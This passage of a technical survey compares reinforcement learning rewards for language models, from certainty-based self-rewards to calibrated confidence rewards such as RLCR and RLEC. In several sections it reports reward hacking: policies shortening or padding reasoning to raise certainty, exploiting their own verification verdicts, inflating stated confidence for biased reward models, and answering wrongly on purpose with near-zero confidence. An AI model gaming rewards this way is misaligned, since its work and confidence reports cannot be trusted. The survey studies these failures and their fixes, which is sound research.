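Jin and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model already fine-tuned to reason at length, on 6,753 competitive programming problems. They used GRPO with 16 rollouts per problem and no KL penalty, and compared a reward for passing tests with four certainty rewards, each averaged over tokens. They evaluated the models on 279 LiveCodeBench problems.

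With the test-based reward, accuracy reached 15.4% after 100 updates. The certainty rewards peaked early and then declined:

| Certainty reward | Peak accuracy (update) | Accuracy at end of run (update) |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 16.6% (30) | 13.9% (160) |
| Self-certainty | 15.2% (50) | 9.3% (200) |
| Averaged log-probability | 15.1% (50) | 13.9% (170) |
| Top-two gap | 15.0% (40) | 13.3% (150) |

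The token-entropy peak exceeds the 15.4% by only about three problems and is the best of many checkpoints, so it is weak evidence that certainty was ever the better reward. When Jin and colleagues let the models write up to 16,000 tokens during evaluation, the test-based policy scored 17.9% after 80 updates and the best certainty policy scored 14.7%.

Under all four certainty rewards, responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 after 100 updates, compared with about 5,300 under the test-based reward. Long reasoning contains many points where the model is unsure how to continue, so leaving it out raises the average certainty. The density of words associated with reasoning fell by more than half, and repetition rose.

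The policies also lost solutions they could previously reach. Under the top-two-gap reward, the share of AIME 2024 problems solved at least once in 32 attempts fell from 76.7% to 60.0% between updates 80 and 105.

By the end of longer runs, three of the four rewards instead produced responses of about 8,000 tokens, close to the limit, with almost no entropy. Accuracy was still above 13%, so the policy presumably wrote a program and then filled the remaining space with predictable text. Jin and colleagues link these long outputs to the number of rollouts, because runs with 8 or 12 rollouts per problem ended with short outputs. But at least some of those runs stopped much earlier in training, so the long outputs may be a later stage of the same collapse.

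Run length also complicates their finding that fewer rollouts slow the decline. With self-certainty, accuracy was 14.6% with eight rollouts and 14.2% with twelve, but those runs stopped after 80 and 70 updates, while the 9.3% with sixteen rollouts comes from update 200. Response length is a fairer comparison. It was still above 3,000 tokens when the eight- and twelve-rollout runs ended, but with sixteen rollouts it was below 1,000 by update 90.

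For all four rewards, final accuracy was lower at a sampling temperature of 1.2 than at 0.8, which is evidence against Jin and colleagues' advice to use high temperatures. A KL penalty of 0.005 slowed the changes but did not stop them. With three passes over each batch of rollouts instead of one, the test-based policy's accuracy rose to 17.7%, while the token-entropy policy's fell to 8.3%. The test-based run also used a different clipping setting.

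### Certainty and correctness after training

Jin and colleagues then measured how well certainty separated correct from incorrect programs after 105 updates. They used the rank-biserial correlation, which is 1 if every correct program scores above every incorrect one and 0 if the ranking is no better than chance. Zhou and colleagues' 62% ranking accuracy for self-certainty within questions corresponds to a correlation of 0.24. The correlation was higher on all four certainty measures for the policy trained with tests than for the one trained on self-certainty. Training on self-certainty had raised the scores of both correct and incorrect programs, which narrowed the gap between them.

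Zhao and colleagues had found the opposite in mathematics, where self-certainty separated right from wrong answers best in the Intuitor policy. Their runs were shorter and used a KL penalty. Both analyses pool answers to different problems, so neither isolates GRPO's comparison between answers to the same problem.

### Larger models and random rewards

Qwen3-4B did much better. With up to 16,000 tokens per response, self-certainty reached 41.5% on the same LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 34.6% for the test-based reward, and it stayed ahead through update 105. On a newer set of LiveCodeBench problems, self-certainty scored 26.3% and the test-based reward 26.5%. Jin and colleagues suggest that a more capable model can learn from certainty without severe collapse. But if the untrained model often hit the token limit, a reward that shortens responses could raise its score just by letting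 more of them finish.

A random-reward control would have helped here, but Jin and colleagues ran one only on the other two models in this comparison. On the 1.5B model with the longer limit, random rewards scored 15.2% on the main LiveCodeBench set, slightly above the best certainty reward at 14.5%. They also beat all four certainty rewards on AIME 2024. On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, random and certainty rewards scored about the same. Rewards based on tests did better than both on each model, so these models could learn something from the programming problems that they did not learn with certainty rewards.

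### Certainty training as a warm start

Certainty training might still be useful before test-based training, because it would reduce the number of updates that need test suites. Jin and colleagues took policies from several stages of certainty training and gave each 40 more updates with the test-based reward:

| Certainty reward used first | Best after 50 certainty updates | Best after 105 certainty updates |
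|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.1% | 12.0% |
| Token entropy | 15.1% | 14.8% |
| Top-two gap | 14.6% | 14.2% |
| Averaged log-probability | 14.3% | 13.9% |

None of these beat the 15.4% from test-based training alone. The best warm starts nearly matched it with fewer test-based updates, but without the score of a policy that had 40 such updates and no warm start, it is unclear whether the warm start helped.

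Jin and colleagues conclude that GRPO cannot repair a collapsed policy. This seems too strong, because the token-entropy policy started with almost no entropy and was still improving when its 40 updates ended. The policy trained on averaged log-probability, however, got worse again, falling to 12.9%. Jin and colleagues advise obtaining verifiable rewards where possible and otherwise using certainty only early in training.

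They also tried training directly on the 279 test problems. Collapse came later, at around update 70, but self-certainty still lowered accuracy from 16% to 10%. Certainty rewards keep producing updates after the rollouts agree, unlike majority voting, which was stable on He and colleagues' small sets.

### Combining votes with self-certainty

A vote ignores the reasoning, and self-certainty ignores the answer. Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, combine the two so that a policy cannot earn the full reward by exploiting only one of them. Each rollout gets the share of the group that reached the same answer, plus its self-certainty. (A small bonus for correct formatting is part of the answer reward.)

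The order of the arithmetic matters because self-certainty varies over a much wider range than answer shares. Take the earlier group of four rollouts with self-certainty scores of 18, 20, 22 and 24, of which only the most certain is wrong, and suppose that the three right ones agree:

| Answer | Answer share | Self-certainty | Advantage if added first | Advantage if normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
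| Right | 0.75 | 18 | −1.39 | −0.38 |
| Right | 0.75 | 20 | −0.42 | +0.07 |
| Right | 0.75 | 22 | +0.54 | +0.51 |
| Wrong | 0.25 | 24 | +1.27 | −0.20 |

If GRPO normalises the sum of the two rewards, the vote has little effect. Joarder and colleagues therefore normalise each reward separately within the group and then average the two. In this example, their method makes the wrong answer less likely, although it penalises the least certain right answer even more. In their experiments, a policy trained on the normalised sum scored 46.5% on GSM8K after 280 updates, compared with 67.2% for separate normalisation. But if the majority is wrong, both versions favour the confident answers within that majority.

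The method also includes a penalty called KL-Cov, which Joarder and colleagues adapted from work by Cui and colleagues. For each token in a batch, it computes

$$\big(\log p - \overline{\log p}\big)\,\big(A - \bar A\big),$$

where $p$ is the token's probability, $A$ is its advantage, and the bars are averages over the batch. The product is large when training is about to make an already likely token more likely, or an already unlikely one less likely. Both changes concentrate the distribution. For the 2% of tokens with the highest values, KL-Cov replaces clipping with a penalty on changes in the token's probability.

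Joarder and colleagues trained for 340 updates, or almost six passes through the MATH training problems. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K accuracy changed as follows:

| Reward | Peak | Update 160 | End of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 74.9% | 74.9% | 73.2% |
| Self-certainty | 72.9% | 22.4% | 0.0% |
| Self-certainty with KL-Cov | 72.6% | 46.2% | below 1% |
| Answer shares | 75.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
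| Both rewards | 73.2% | 69.5% | 1.1% |
| Both rewards with KL-Cov | 73.0% | 68.3% | 64.9% |

(The runs with answer shares alone and with self-certainty plus KL-Cov ended after 280 updates.)

Scoring self-certainty with the current policy does not prevent collapse. The original Intuitor experiments left this question open because their main runs stopped after 58 updates. Joarder and colleagues also scored certainty with the current policy, using Intuitor's learning rate, KL coefficient and number of rollouts, and almost the same number of problems per update. Accuracy peaked after 40 updates and was zero from update 200. The collapsed policy wrote about 100 tokens, announcing a step-by-step plan and repeating the heading of its first step without giving an answer. The 3B and 7B models' accuracy on GSM8K also fell to zero, after only 100 updates for the 7B model.

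Without KL-Cov, the combined reward only delayed collapse on the 1.5B model, where accuracy fell from 56.6% to 1.1% between updates 240 and 260. With KL-Cov, none of the four models tested collapsed. The 3B model kept 95% of its peak GSM8K accuracy after 340 updates, the 7B model was at its peak after 240, and Qwen3-1.7B-Base kept 98% after 200.

This is the best evidence that a reward built from internal signals can stay stable well past the point where its parts fail. It doesn't prove that such a reward prevents collapse, because the 1.5B model lost eight points after its peak, the learning rate approached zero towards the end, and each result comes from a single run. The most stable majority-vote run by He and colleagues lasted about 1,000 updates before it collapsed. Joarder and colleagues claim only that their method resists collapse, not that it is immune.

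It is also unclear why KL-Cov works. Training was about equally stable with penalty coefficients of 0.0005, 0.05 and 0.1, so removing the clipping from the selected tokens may matter more than the penalty. A run with neither clipping nor a penalty on those tokens would test this.

Xing and colleagues had earlier combined their certainty-weighted vote with a reward for the reasoning. The reasoning reward averages the gap between the two most likely tokens over the response, with the most weight on positions where entropy is high, because a clear preference is more informative there. They also multiply the answer reward by the highest confidence among rollouts that support the winning answer, divided by the highest in the whole group. In GRPO this factor would cancel if the answer reward were used alone, because it is the same for every winning rollout. When the reasoning reward is added, the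 factor reduces the vote's influence if the most confident rollout disagrees. Every part of the combined reward still comes from the policy's own probabilities and answers.

### Votes on rephrased questions

Another approach is to take the vote from different rollouts than the ones being rewarded. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) pairs each training question with a rephrased version that has the same answer. The policy answers both, and the majority answer to each version becomes the pseudo-label for the other, so an error that depends on the wording doesn't reinforce itself. For example, if most rollouts answer 5 to the original question and 7 to the rephrased one, the policy is rewarded for answering 7 to the original and 5 to the rephrased version.

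Rephrasing does not remove the reward for a policy that answers 1 to everything, because its answers to both versions agree. In Ding's terms, this is a shared shift, which moves both answers in the same direction. Rephrasing does make such a policy harder to reach, and Zhang and colleagues describe the benefit the same way.

A second version of the method takes the votes from a teacher, a slowly changing average of the policy's past parameters:

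$$\text{teacher} \leftarrow \alpha \cdot \text{teacher} + (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{policy}.$$

With $\alpha$ fixed at 0.99, for example, half of each teacher parameter's value would come from policies more than about 69 updates old. In practice $\alpha$ rises during training, so the teacher follows the policy quickly at first and then increasingly slowly. This gradual updating is a compromise between Shafayat and colleagues' fixed pseudo-labels, which were stable but could not improve, and a fresh vote at every update. A policy that suddenly answered 1 to everything would get almost no reward, because the teacher would still give the old answers. But if the policy drifted slowly, the teacher could eventually drift with it. A third version combines the two ideas by taking the vote from the teacher's answers to the rephrased questions.

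After training Qwen3-8B-Base on MATH, Zhang and colleagues report these accuracies:

| Reward | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 72.4% | 27.8% | 20.9% | 3.8% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 87.3% | 54.2% | 17.2% |
| Self-certainty | 80.2% | 80.7% | 50.8% | 15.7% |
| Majority vote | 79.8% | 89.8% | 49.1% | 15.8% |
| Rephrased questions | 81.2% | 93.7% | 51.2% | 15.1% |
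| Slow teacher | 80.8% | 92.4% | 53.5% | 14.5% |
| Both | 81.4% | 91.0% | 54.1% | 13.3% |

The improvements over an ordinary majority vote are modest, and all three versions score lower on AIME. The GSM8K column is hard to interpret, since an untrained score of 27.8% for an 8-billion-parameter model suggests a problem with answer format. The main benefit is stability, as Zhang and colleagues' training curves show no collapse where other internal rewards fail. The slow teacher gives the better reason to expect this stability to last, but its votes still come from the same policy, so both mechanisms are more likely to delay collapse than prevent it.

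### Confident mistakes

In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) examined which reward errors do the most damage. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on artificial arithmetic problems with known answers and corrupted the correct rewards, varying the number of errors, the balance between rewarding wrong answers and failing to reward right ones, and how closely the rewards followed the policy's own preferences.

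More reward errors lowered the accuracy that training could reach, and eventually caused collapse. At the same error rate, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones, because it pushes the policy towards mistakes instead of only weakening the push towards correct answers. Tying rewards to the answers the policy already favoured helped when those answers were right and hurt when they were wrong. Tan and colleagues call the second case a self-confirming loop, because the policy's confidence in a wrong answer leads to a reward for that answer, which makes the policy more confident of it.

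Suppose that six of ten rollouts answer 5, three answer 7 and one answers 4. The average error is the gap between the reward each rollout gets and the one an answer key would give it:

| Correct answer | Error with a majority vote | Error with answer shares |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.58 |

A majority vote has a smaller error than answer shares unless the majority is wrong. Answer shares then have the smaller error, but this is not enough to correct the policy. When the correct answer is 7, GRPO with answer shares still gives each answer of 5 an advantage of +0.78 and each answer of 7 an advantage of −0.89.

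Tan and colleagues' remedy, RLER, trains several policies and pools their answers. Its reward lies between the majority vote and the answer share, and moves closer to the vote as the policies become more confident. When they are unsure, RLER also drops more of the rollouts that gave the majority answer, so a low-confidence majority has less influence. Each policy trains on a different subset of the questions to keep the group diverse, and RLER merges the policies into one model at the end.

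RLER improved results by 6.2% over the best method that used a single policy's own rewards, and came within 3.6% of training on correct answers. Tan and colleagues also report fewer reward errors and stable training as the number of unlabelled examples grew. RLER weakens the loop because pooling can correct a mistake that only one policy makes, but it has no outside check. If all the policies favour the same wrong answer, the pooled vote rewards it with even greater confidence, just as an ensemble of reward models cannot detect an error that all its members share.

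*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) converts self-certainty into rewards of 0 or 1 by comparing rollouts, and uses this feedback selectively. It reports larger gains than earlier internal rewards produced, but like them it relies on the policy's own certainty.

### Self-verification on Countdown

He and colleagues tried a reward based on checking the answer. In the Countdown task, the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. With 4, 7 and 9 and a target of 37, a solution is 4 × 7 + 9. Three numbers, each used once, can be combined in up to 192 ways by varying the order, operations and brackets, and four numbers in up to 7,680. A solution can be checked with a single calculation, even though finding it can take a long search.

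Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base were trained on 4,000 Countdown problems. The model wrote a solution and was then prompted to judge whether it was correct, and this verdict became the reward. Both models were more accurate on new problems when trained with this reward than with averaged log-probability.

Early in training, the policy began to exploit its own verdicts. The share of rewards that matched the true result fell until around update 200, then recovered and settled above 50%. True accuracy rose throughout. He et al. interpret the recovery as a sign that the model was learning to solve the problems and that the reward was hard to exploit. The rise in accuracy supports the first claim. The second is less certain, because rewards that are right only a little more than half the time would be a poor check.

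The method also depended on how well the model followed instructions. An instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B started above 60% accuracy and improved to over 80% with either of two verification prompts. The base model succeeded with only one of them.

Self-verification differs from certainty because its verdict can depend on a fact outside the policy's preferences. If the policy confidently writes 4 × 9 + 7 for a target of 37, a certainty-based reward is high, and a majority vote also rewards the expression if enough rollouts repeat it. A correct check computes 43 and gives no reward, however certain the policy was.

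For this reason He and colleagues classify self-verification as an external reward, and they argue that such checks stay reliable as the policy improves. Checks by a calculator or a program that runs the code do stay reliable, but in this experiment the model that wrote the solution also judged it, and training could change its verdicts. A short program could have checked every Countdown answer without error. A harder and more useful test would be a task that no program can check but that a model can judge more reliably than it can solve.

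## Using a model's stated confidence in PPO and GRPO rewards

A policy that writes a confidence level after its answer, such as "9 out of 10", can raise the number without improving the answer. Any reward that favours high numbers will therefore teach the policy to write them. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary reward models do favour high numbers, although nobody designed them to.

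### Reward models prefer confident answers

Leng and colleagues took about 3,000 pairs of a better and a worse response from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. They added a confidence score to each response, drawn at random from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. In two of the tests, they compared a response with an identical copy that differed only in this number:

| Comparison and choice | ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Llama-3-8b-rm-mixture | Tulu-2-DPO-7B |
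|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence scores: chose the better response | 92% | 83% | 75% |
| Two copies of the better response: chose high confidence | 97% | 97% | 60% |
| Two copies of the worse response: chose high confidence | 87% | 94% | 59% |
| Better response with low confidence, worse with high: chose the better response | 41% | 48% | 64% |

The first two are reward models of the kind used in PPO, and a confidence score alone made them choose the worse response more than half the time. The third is a policy trained with DPO, scored by its implicit reward, and its bias was much weaker.

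A policy trained with PPO can exploit this bias by giving the same answer with a confidence score of 10 instead of 3. Leng and colleagues tested this by asking for a confidence score in a quarter of the single-turn training prompts while keeping the biased reward model. They measured calibration on six datasets, with and without step-by-step reasoning. On Llama3-8B, calibration error was higher than after PPO without these requests in 9 of the 12 comparisons, and on some datasets the policy's confidence no longer separated right from wrong answers at all. On Mistral-7B, the error was higher in only 6 of 12.

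The evidence that plain PPO causes overconfidence is weaker. Leng and colleagues write that it made calibration worse than in the fine-tuned starting models, but calibration error rose in only 11 of their 24 comparisons. Calibration error also depends on accuracy. If a model always claims to be certain, its calibration error equals its error rate, so getting more answers right is enough to lower it.

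### PPO-M and PPO-C

The first correction, PPO-M, retrains the reward model before PPO begins. Let $y_w$ be the preferred response, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $h$ and $\ell$ a high and a low confidence score. The loss on each pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(y_w,h) - r(y_w,\ell)\big) - \log \sigma\big(r(y_l,\ell) - r(y_l,h)\big).$$

The first term trains the reward model to prefer high confidence after a good response, and the second trains it to prefer low confidence after a bad one. Both terms use only the existing preference data. After retraining, Llama-3-8b-rm-mixture chose the high-confidence copy 64% of the time for the better response and 38% of the time for the worse one. It no longer preferred high confidence regardless of quality, but it still preferred the wrong confidence level in more than a third of cases.

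PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how PPO uses its score. It removes the stated confidence from the response, scores what remains as $\hat r$, and compares this with a running average $\Delta$ of past scores. After each batch with mean score $\bar r_t$, the average becomes $\Delta_t = 0.1\,\bar r_t + 0.9\,\Delta_{t-1}$. With the stated confidence $s$ rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the reward is

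$$r = \hat r + w\,(\hat r - \Delta)(s - 0.5).$$

Leng and colleagues set $w = 2$, which simplifies the formula to $r = \Delta + 2s(\hat r - \Delta)$. The stated confidence works like the stake in a bet that the response is better than average. If the running average is 1, any response with zero confidence earns 1. With full confidence, a response that scores 3 earns 5, and one that scores −1 earns −3.

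This kind of bet discourages confidence in poor answers, but it doesn't teach the policy to state accurate probabilities. The reward is linear in $s$, so the best choice is 1 if the response is expected to beat the average and 0 if it isn't. A response with zero confidence also gets the same reward whatever its quality, which removes the incentive to improve it. Finally, the reward model determines which responses count as better than average, and it may be wrong.

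Both methods nevertheless lowered calibration error on nearly every dataset. The table gives the error in percentage points when the models reasoned step by step:

| Dataset | Llama3-8B: PPO | PPO-M | PPO-C | Mistral-7B: PPO | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 25.7 | 19.1 | 15.5 | 41.5 | 33.8 | 37.7 |
| SciQ (science) | 8.6 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 11.3 | 3.9 | 8.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 17.7 | 15.6 | 11.7 | 18.7 | 11.6 | 13.1 |
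| TruthfulQA | 47.3 | 42.8 | 32.9 | 36.8 | 31.4 | 32.1 |
| Object counting | 36.5 | 28.6 | 25.3 | 46.0 | 41.3 | 43.4 |
| Professional knowledge | 43.1 | 43.3 | 38.0 | 47.8 | 40.9 | 42.5 |

Leng and colleagues highlight their result for PPO-M with Llama3-8B on GSM8K, where calibration error was 6.44 points lower and accuracy 2.73 points higher than in the run that prompted for confidence but kept the biased reward model. The policy from that comparison run was right 74.3% of the time and had a calibration error of 25.5 points, almost what it would have had if it had always stated full certainty. The gain in accuracy alone would therefore have removed about 2.7 of the 6.44 points. Compared with plain PPO, calibration error was 6.57 points lower and accuracy 3.11 points higher.

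Stated confidence did not reliably become more informative when error fell. It ranked right answers above wrong ones better after PPO-M than after plain PPO in 13 of 24 comparisons, and better after PPO-C in 16. Much of the drop in error probably came from the models stating lower confidence overall. General chat ability stayed about the same as after plain PPO.

### CDPO

Because a DPO policy contains an implicit reward, the PPO-M loss also works without a reward model. Calibrated DPO (CDPO) adds it to the usual loss with a coefficient $w$, and $r$ now stands for the implicit reward:

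$$\begin{aligned} L_{\text{CDPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big) - w\big[&\log \sigma\big(r(y_w,h) - r(y_w,\ell)\big) \\ &+ \log \sigma\big(r(y_l,\ell) - r(y_l,h)\big)\big]. \end{aligned}$$

Leng and colleagues applied CDPO to a version of Mistral-7B already trained with DPO. With step-by-step reasoning on GSM8K, calibration error fell from 41.8 to 18.9 points and the ranking score rose from 0.53 to 0.72, so here the stated confidence did become more informative. Ordinary DPO on the same extra data lowered calibration error to 34.6 points. They claim reductions of over 50% on TruthfulQA, CommonsenseQA and professional knowledge, but the reduction on professional knowledge was about 40%. On SciQ, ordinary DPO on the extra data had a lower calibration error than CDPO.

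### Scoring confidence against the right answer

A proper scoring rule is a way of grading probabilities under which a forecaster does best, on average, by stating the true probability. The best-known one is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used it in a GRPO reward called RLCR, short for Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards. With $z = 1$ for a right answer, $z = 0$ for a wrong one, and $q$ for the stated confidence, the reward is

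$$R = z - (q - z)^2.$$

Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. Stating a confidence of 0.7 earns a reward of $1 - 0.09 = 0.91$ if the answer is right and $-0.49$ if it is wrong, or 0.49 on average. Stating 1.0 earns 1 or −1, or 0.40 on average. If the reward were the stated confidence, stating 1.0 would earn the most whether or not the answer was right.

For an answer that is right with probability $p$, the average reward works out as

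$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The second term is smallest at $q = p$, so the reward favours stating confidence honestly. The policy's reward is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so it also favours giving the answer most likely to be right.

RLCR needs true labels because both parts of its reward depend on whether the answer is right. Unlike Intuitor and TTRL, it therefore cannot train on questions without known answers. The reward grades the model's stated confidence against whether the answer is right, so high confidence alone does not increase the reward.

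Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They also tested it on six other datasets:

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
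|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On unfamiliar datasets, RLCR's calibration error was 0.21, half that of ordinary training but still large. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. In mathematics, RLCR lowered calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy. The separate classifier did equally well there and was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones (0.78 against 0.67), but it requires training and running a second large model.

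The RLCR prompt also asks the model to reason about its uncertainty before stating its confidence as a number, but this request explains little of the gains. Adding it for the model trained on correctness lowered that model's HotpotQA calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while removing it for the RLCR model raised the error from 0.03 to 0.09.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used a reward of $2q - q^2$ for right answers and $-q^2$ for wrong ones, which is RLCR's reward multiplied out. In their factual question-answering tests, calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers with a stated confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% before training to 3.9% after.

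They also trained a model to write an "uncertain" marker in the middle of its reasoning. A right answer earned 5 without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned −2 without it and 0 with it. The share of wrong answers that contained the marker rose from 38.0% to 58.7%. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but better formatting may explain much of that gain, since the share of responses that ended with a proper answer line also rose, from 58.9% to 99.9%.

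### Wrong answers on purpose

The Brier score alone would be a bad reward, because a model could get a perfect score by deliberately answering wrongly and stating zero confidence. Damani and colleagues proved that adding the correctness term removes this incentive, and warned that the incentive would remain if the logarithmic score replaced the Brier score. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out the general conditions and shows that models exploit rewards that violate them.

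Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. If honesty about confidence is optimal, an honest policy's average reward changes with its chance of being right at the rate $f(c) - g(c)$. To avoid rewarding lower accuracy, a right answer must therefore never earn less than a wrong one with the same stated confidence. RLCR meets this condition because the difference is $2c$. If the Brier term counts double, the difference is $4c - 1$, which is negative below 0.25. At a confidence of 0.1, a right answer then earns −0.62 and a wrong one −0.02. Whenever the policy's chance of being right is below 50%, it earns the most by answering wrongly on purpose and stating a confidence near zero. With correctness plus the logarithmic score, this happens below about 65%.

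Tan, Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with each reward. The table shows accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, by difficulty, and on the easiest part of DeepMath, a mathematics dataset:

| Reward | HotpotQA easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness with double Brier term | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
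| Correctness with logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policies gave up most often on hard questions, as expected from the thresholds, sometimes by answering "Unknown" with confidence 0. This is overoptimisation even though the answer key is correct, because the flaw is in how the reward combines correctness and confidence. Easy training data can hide the problem. On BigMath, where the model already did well, the double Brier term lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point at every difficulty level.

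### Too few confidence values to learn from

Even a well-designed reward can only act on the confidence scores the policy produces during training. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that nearly all the stated confidence scores from three open models fell on a few high values. Fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers also clustered at the high values.

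If the policy writes the value $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, and that value earns $u_i$ on average against an overall average of $J$, the gradient for the value's logit (the score that the model converts into a probability) is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right, and the policy states either 0.95 or 0.4 as its confidence. If it states each half the time, the push towards 0.4 is about 0.076. If it states 0.95 in 99% of cases, the push is only 0.003, about 25 times weaker, although 0.4 is better by the same margin. At that rate, a group of eight rollouts would usually not include 0.4.

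When Wang, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, calibration error fell, but the model did not get better during the run at ranking right answers above wrong ones by confidence. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath, a hard benchmark, than on MATH500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Averaged over eight mathematical benchmarks, however, its ranking score rose from 0.72 before training to 0.82, so a narrow range of confidence values limits learning but doesn't rule it out.

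Their remedy, CalibSFT, widens the range by supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. It samples 50 responses to each question and gives each a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own correctness. If the model solves a question 60% of the time, right responses get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3, so the average target is still 0.6. Training uses equal numbers of responses for each target value. The model learns to state low confidence after wrong responses, but it learns reasoning only from right ones.

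Starting RLCR from this model lowered calibration error from 14.5 to 8.6 points in mathematics and from 31.2 to 18.2 in general reasoning. Accuracy rose by almost two points in both. Calibration and ranking also improved with all four other confidence-training methods that Wang, Luo and colleagues tried. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) proposes replacing the written number with a differentiable readout, which would let a scoring rule adjust confidence directly, even if the policy never samples a better value.

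### Whether stated confidence reflects the reasoning

A model could be well calibrated by learning how often it succeeds on each kind of question, without checking its answer. On a question that it gets right 70% of the time, stating 0.7 after every response earns an average RLCR reward of 0.49. If it could tell which responses were right, it would earn an average of 0.70. The reward therefore favours checking each answer, but a policy can earn most of it without doing so.

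Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, looked for this in models that answer questions about images. They compared Qwen3-VL-4B with a version that other researchers had trained for calibration, and replaced parts of each response to see whether the stated confidence changed. When they swapped the reasoning, the distribution of confidence stayed almost the same in 18–23% of comparisons for the original model and 34–48% for the calibrated one. When they swapped the answer, the figures were 58–72% and 78–89%. The model was more confident when they hid its whole response than when they hid three-quarters of it.

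Expressions of doubt also had little effect on confidence. After phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck", the original model's confidence changed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases. The calibrated model's confidence changed that little in only 49.0% of cases, but it did not consistently fall.

These results may not carry over to RLCR, because they come from vision-language models and the calibrated one was trained with a different reward, which scores visual and reasoning confidence separately. However, Yang, Han and colleagues cite an earlier finding that text-only models also state much the same confidence when someone swaps the answer.

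### Training to a confidence target

Some newer rewards give the policy a target for its confidence. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) sets a target for each sentence. Using GRPO, it mainly rewards the policy for stating confidence close to the target, with further terms for the Brier score and correctness.

In another version the user sets the target, and the model must decide whether to answer. If the prompt asks for 90% reliability, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 90%, and otherwise abstain. With a target $p$, a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-p/(1-p)$. If the answer is right with probability $q$, answering earns

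$$q - (1-q)\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{q-p}{1-p}$$

on average, which is positive exactly when $q > p$. An earlier attempt to train a model this way with GRPO failed, as the model behaved the same whatever the target.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Suppose two of four rollouts are wrong and two abstain. At a target of 0.5 the rewards are −1, −1, 0 and 0, and at a target of 0.9 they are −9, −9, 0 and 0. After normalisation the advantages are −1, −1, 1 and 1 in both cases, so the larger penalty has no effect. It has some effect only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

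Their method, RLEC, subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The penalty then matters, but it grows without limit as the target approaches 1, and a few groups with high targets can dominate the update. RLEC therefore multiplies all rewards by $(1-p)^b$ and raises $b$ from 0 to 1 during training. Multiplying every reward for a prompt by the same positive number doesn't change whether answering has a higher expected reward than not answering.

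With Qwen3-4B-Base, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased abstentions from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the answered questions from about 68% to 81%. The model had learned to respond to the target, but at 0.9 its accuracy was still about nine points too low on average over eight benchmarks. On SimpleQA Verified, which asks for obscure facts, accuracy fell short by 38 points on average over all targets.

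He, He and colleagues also compared RLEC with RLCR by discarding every RLCR answer whose stated confidence was below the target. RLEC came closer to the targets with both the 30-billion-parameter and 4-billion-parameter models. On a score that also rewards answering, it did better than RLCR with the larger model but worse with the smaller one. The RLCR model stated confidence only in steps of 0.1, so targets of 0.81 and 0.89 led to the same answers being discarded. RLEC's abstentions rose fairly smoothly as the target increased in steps of 0.01.

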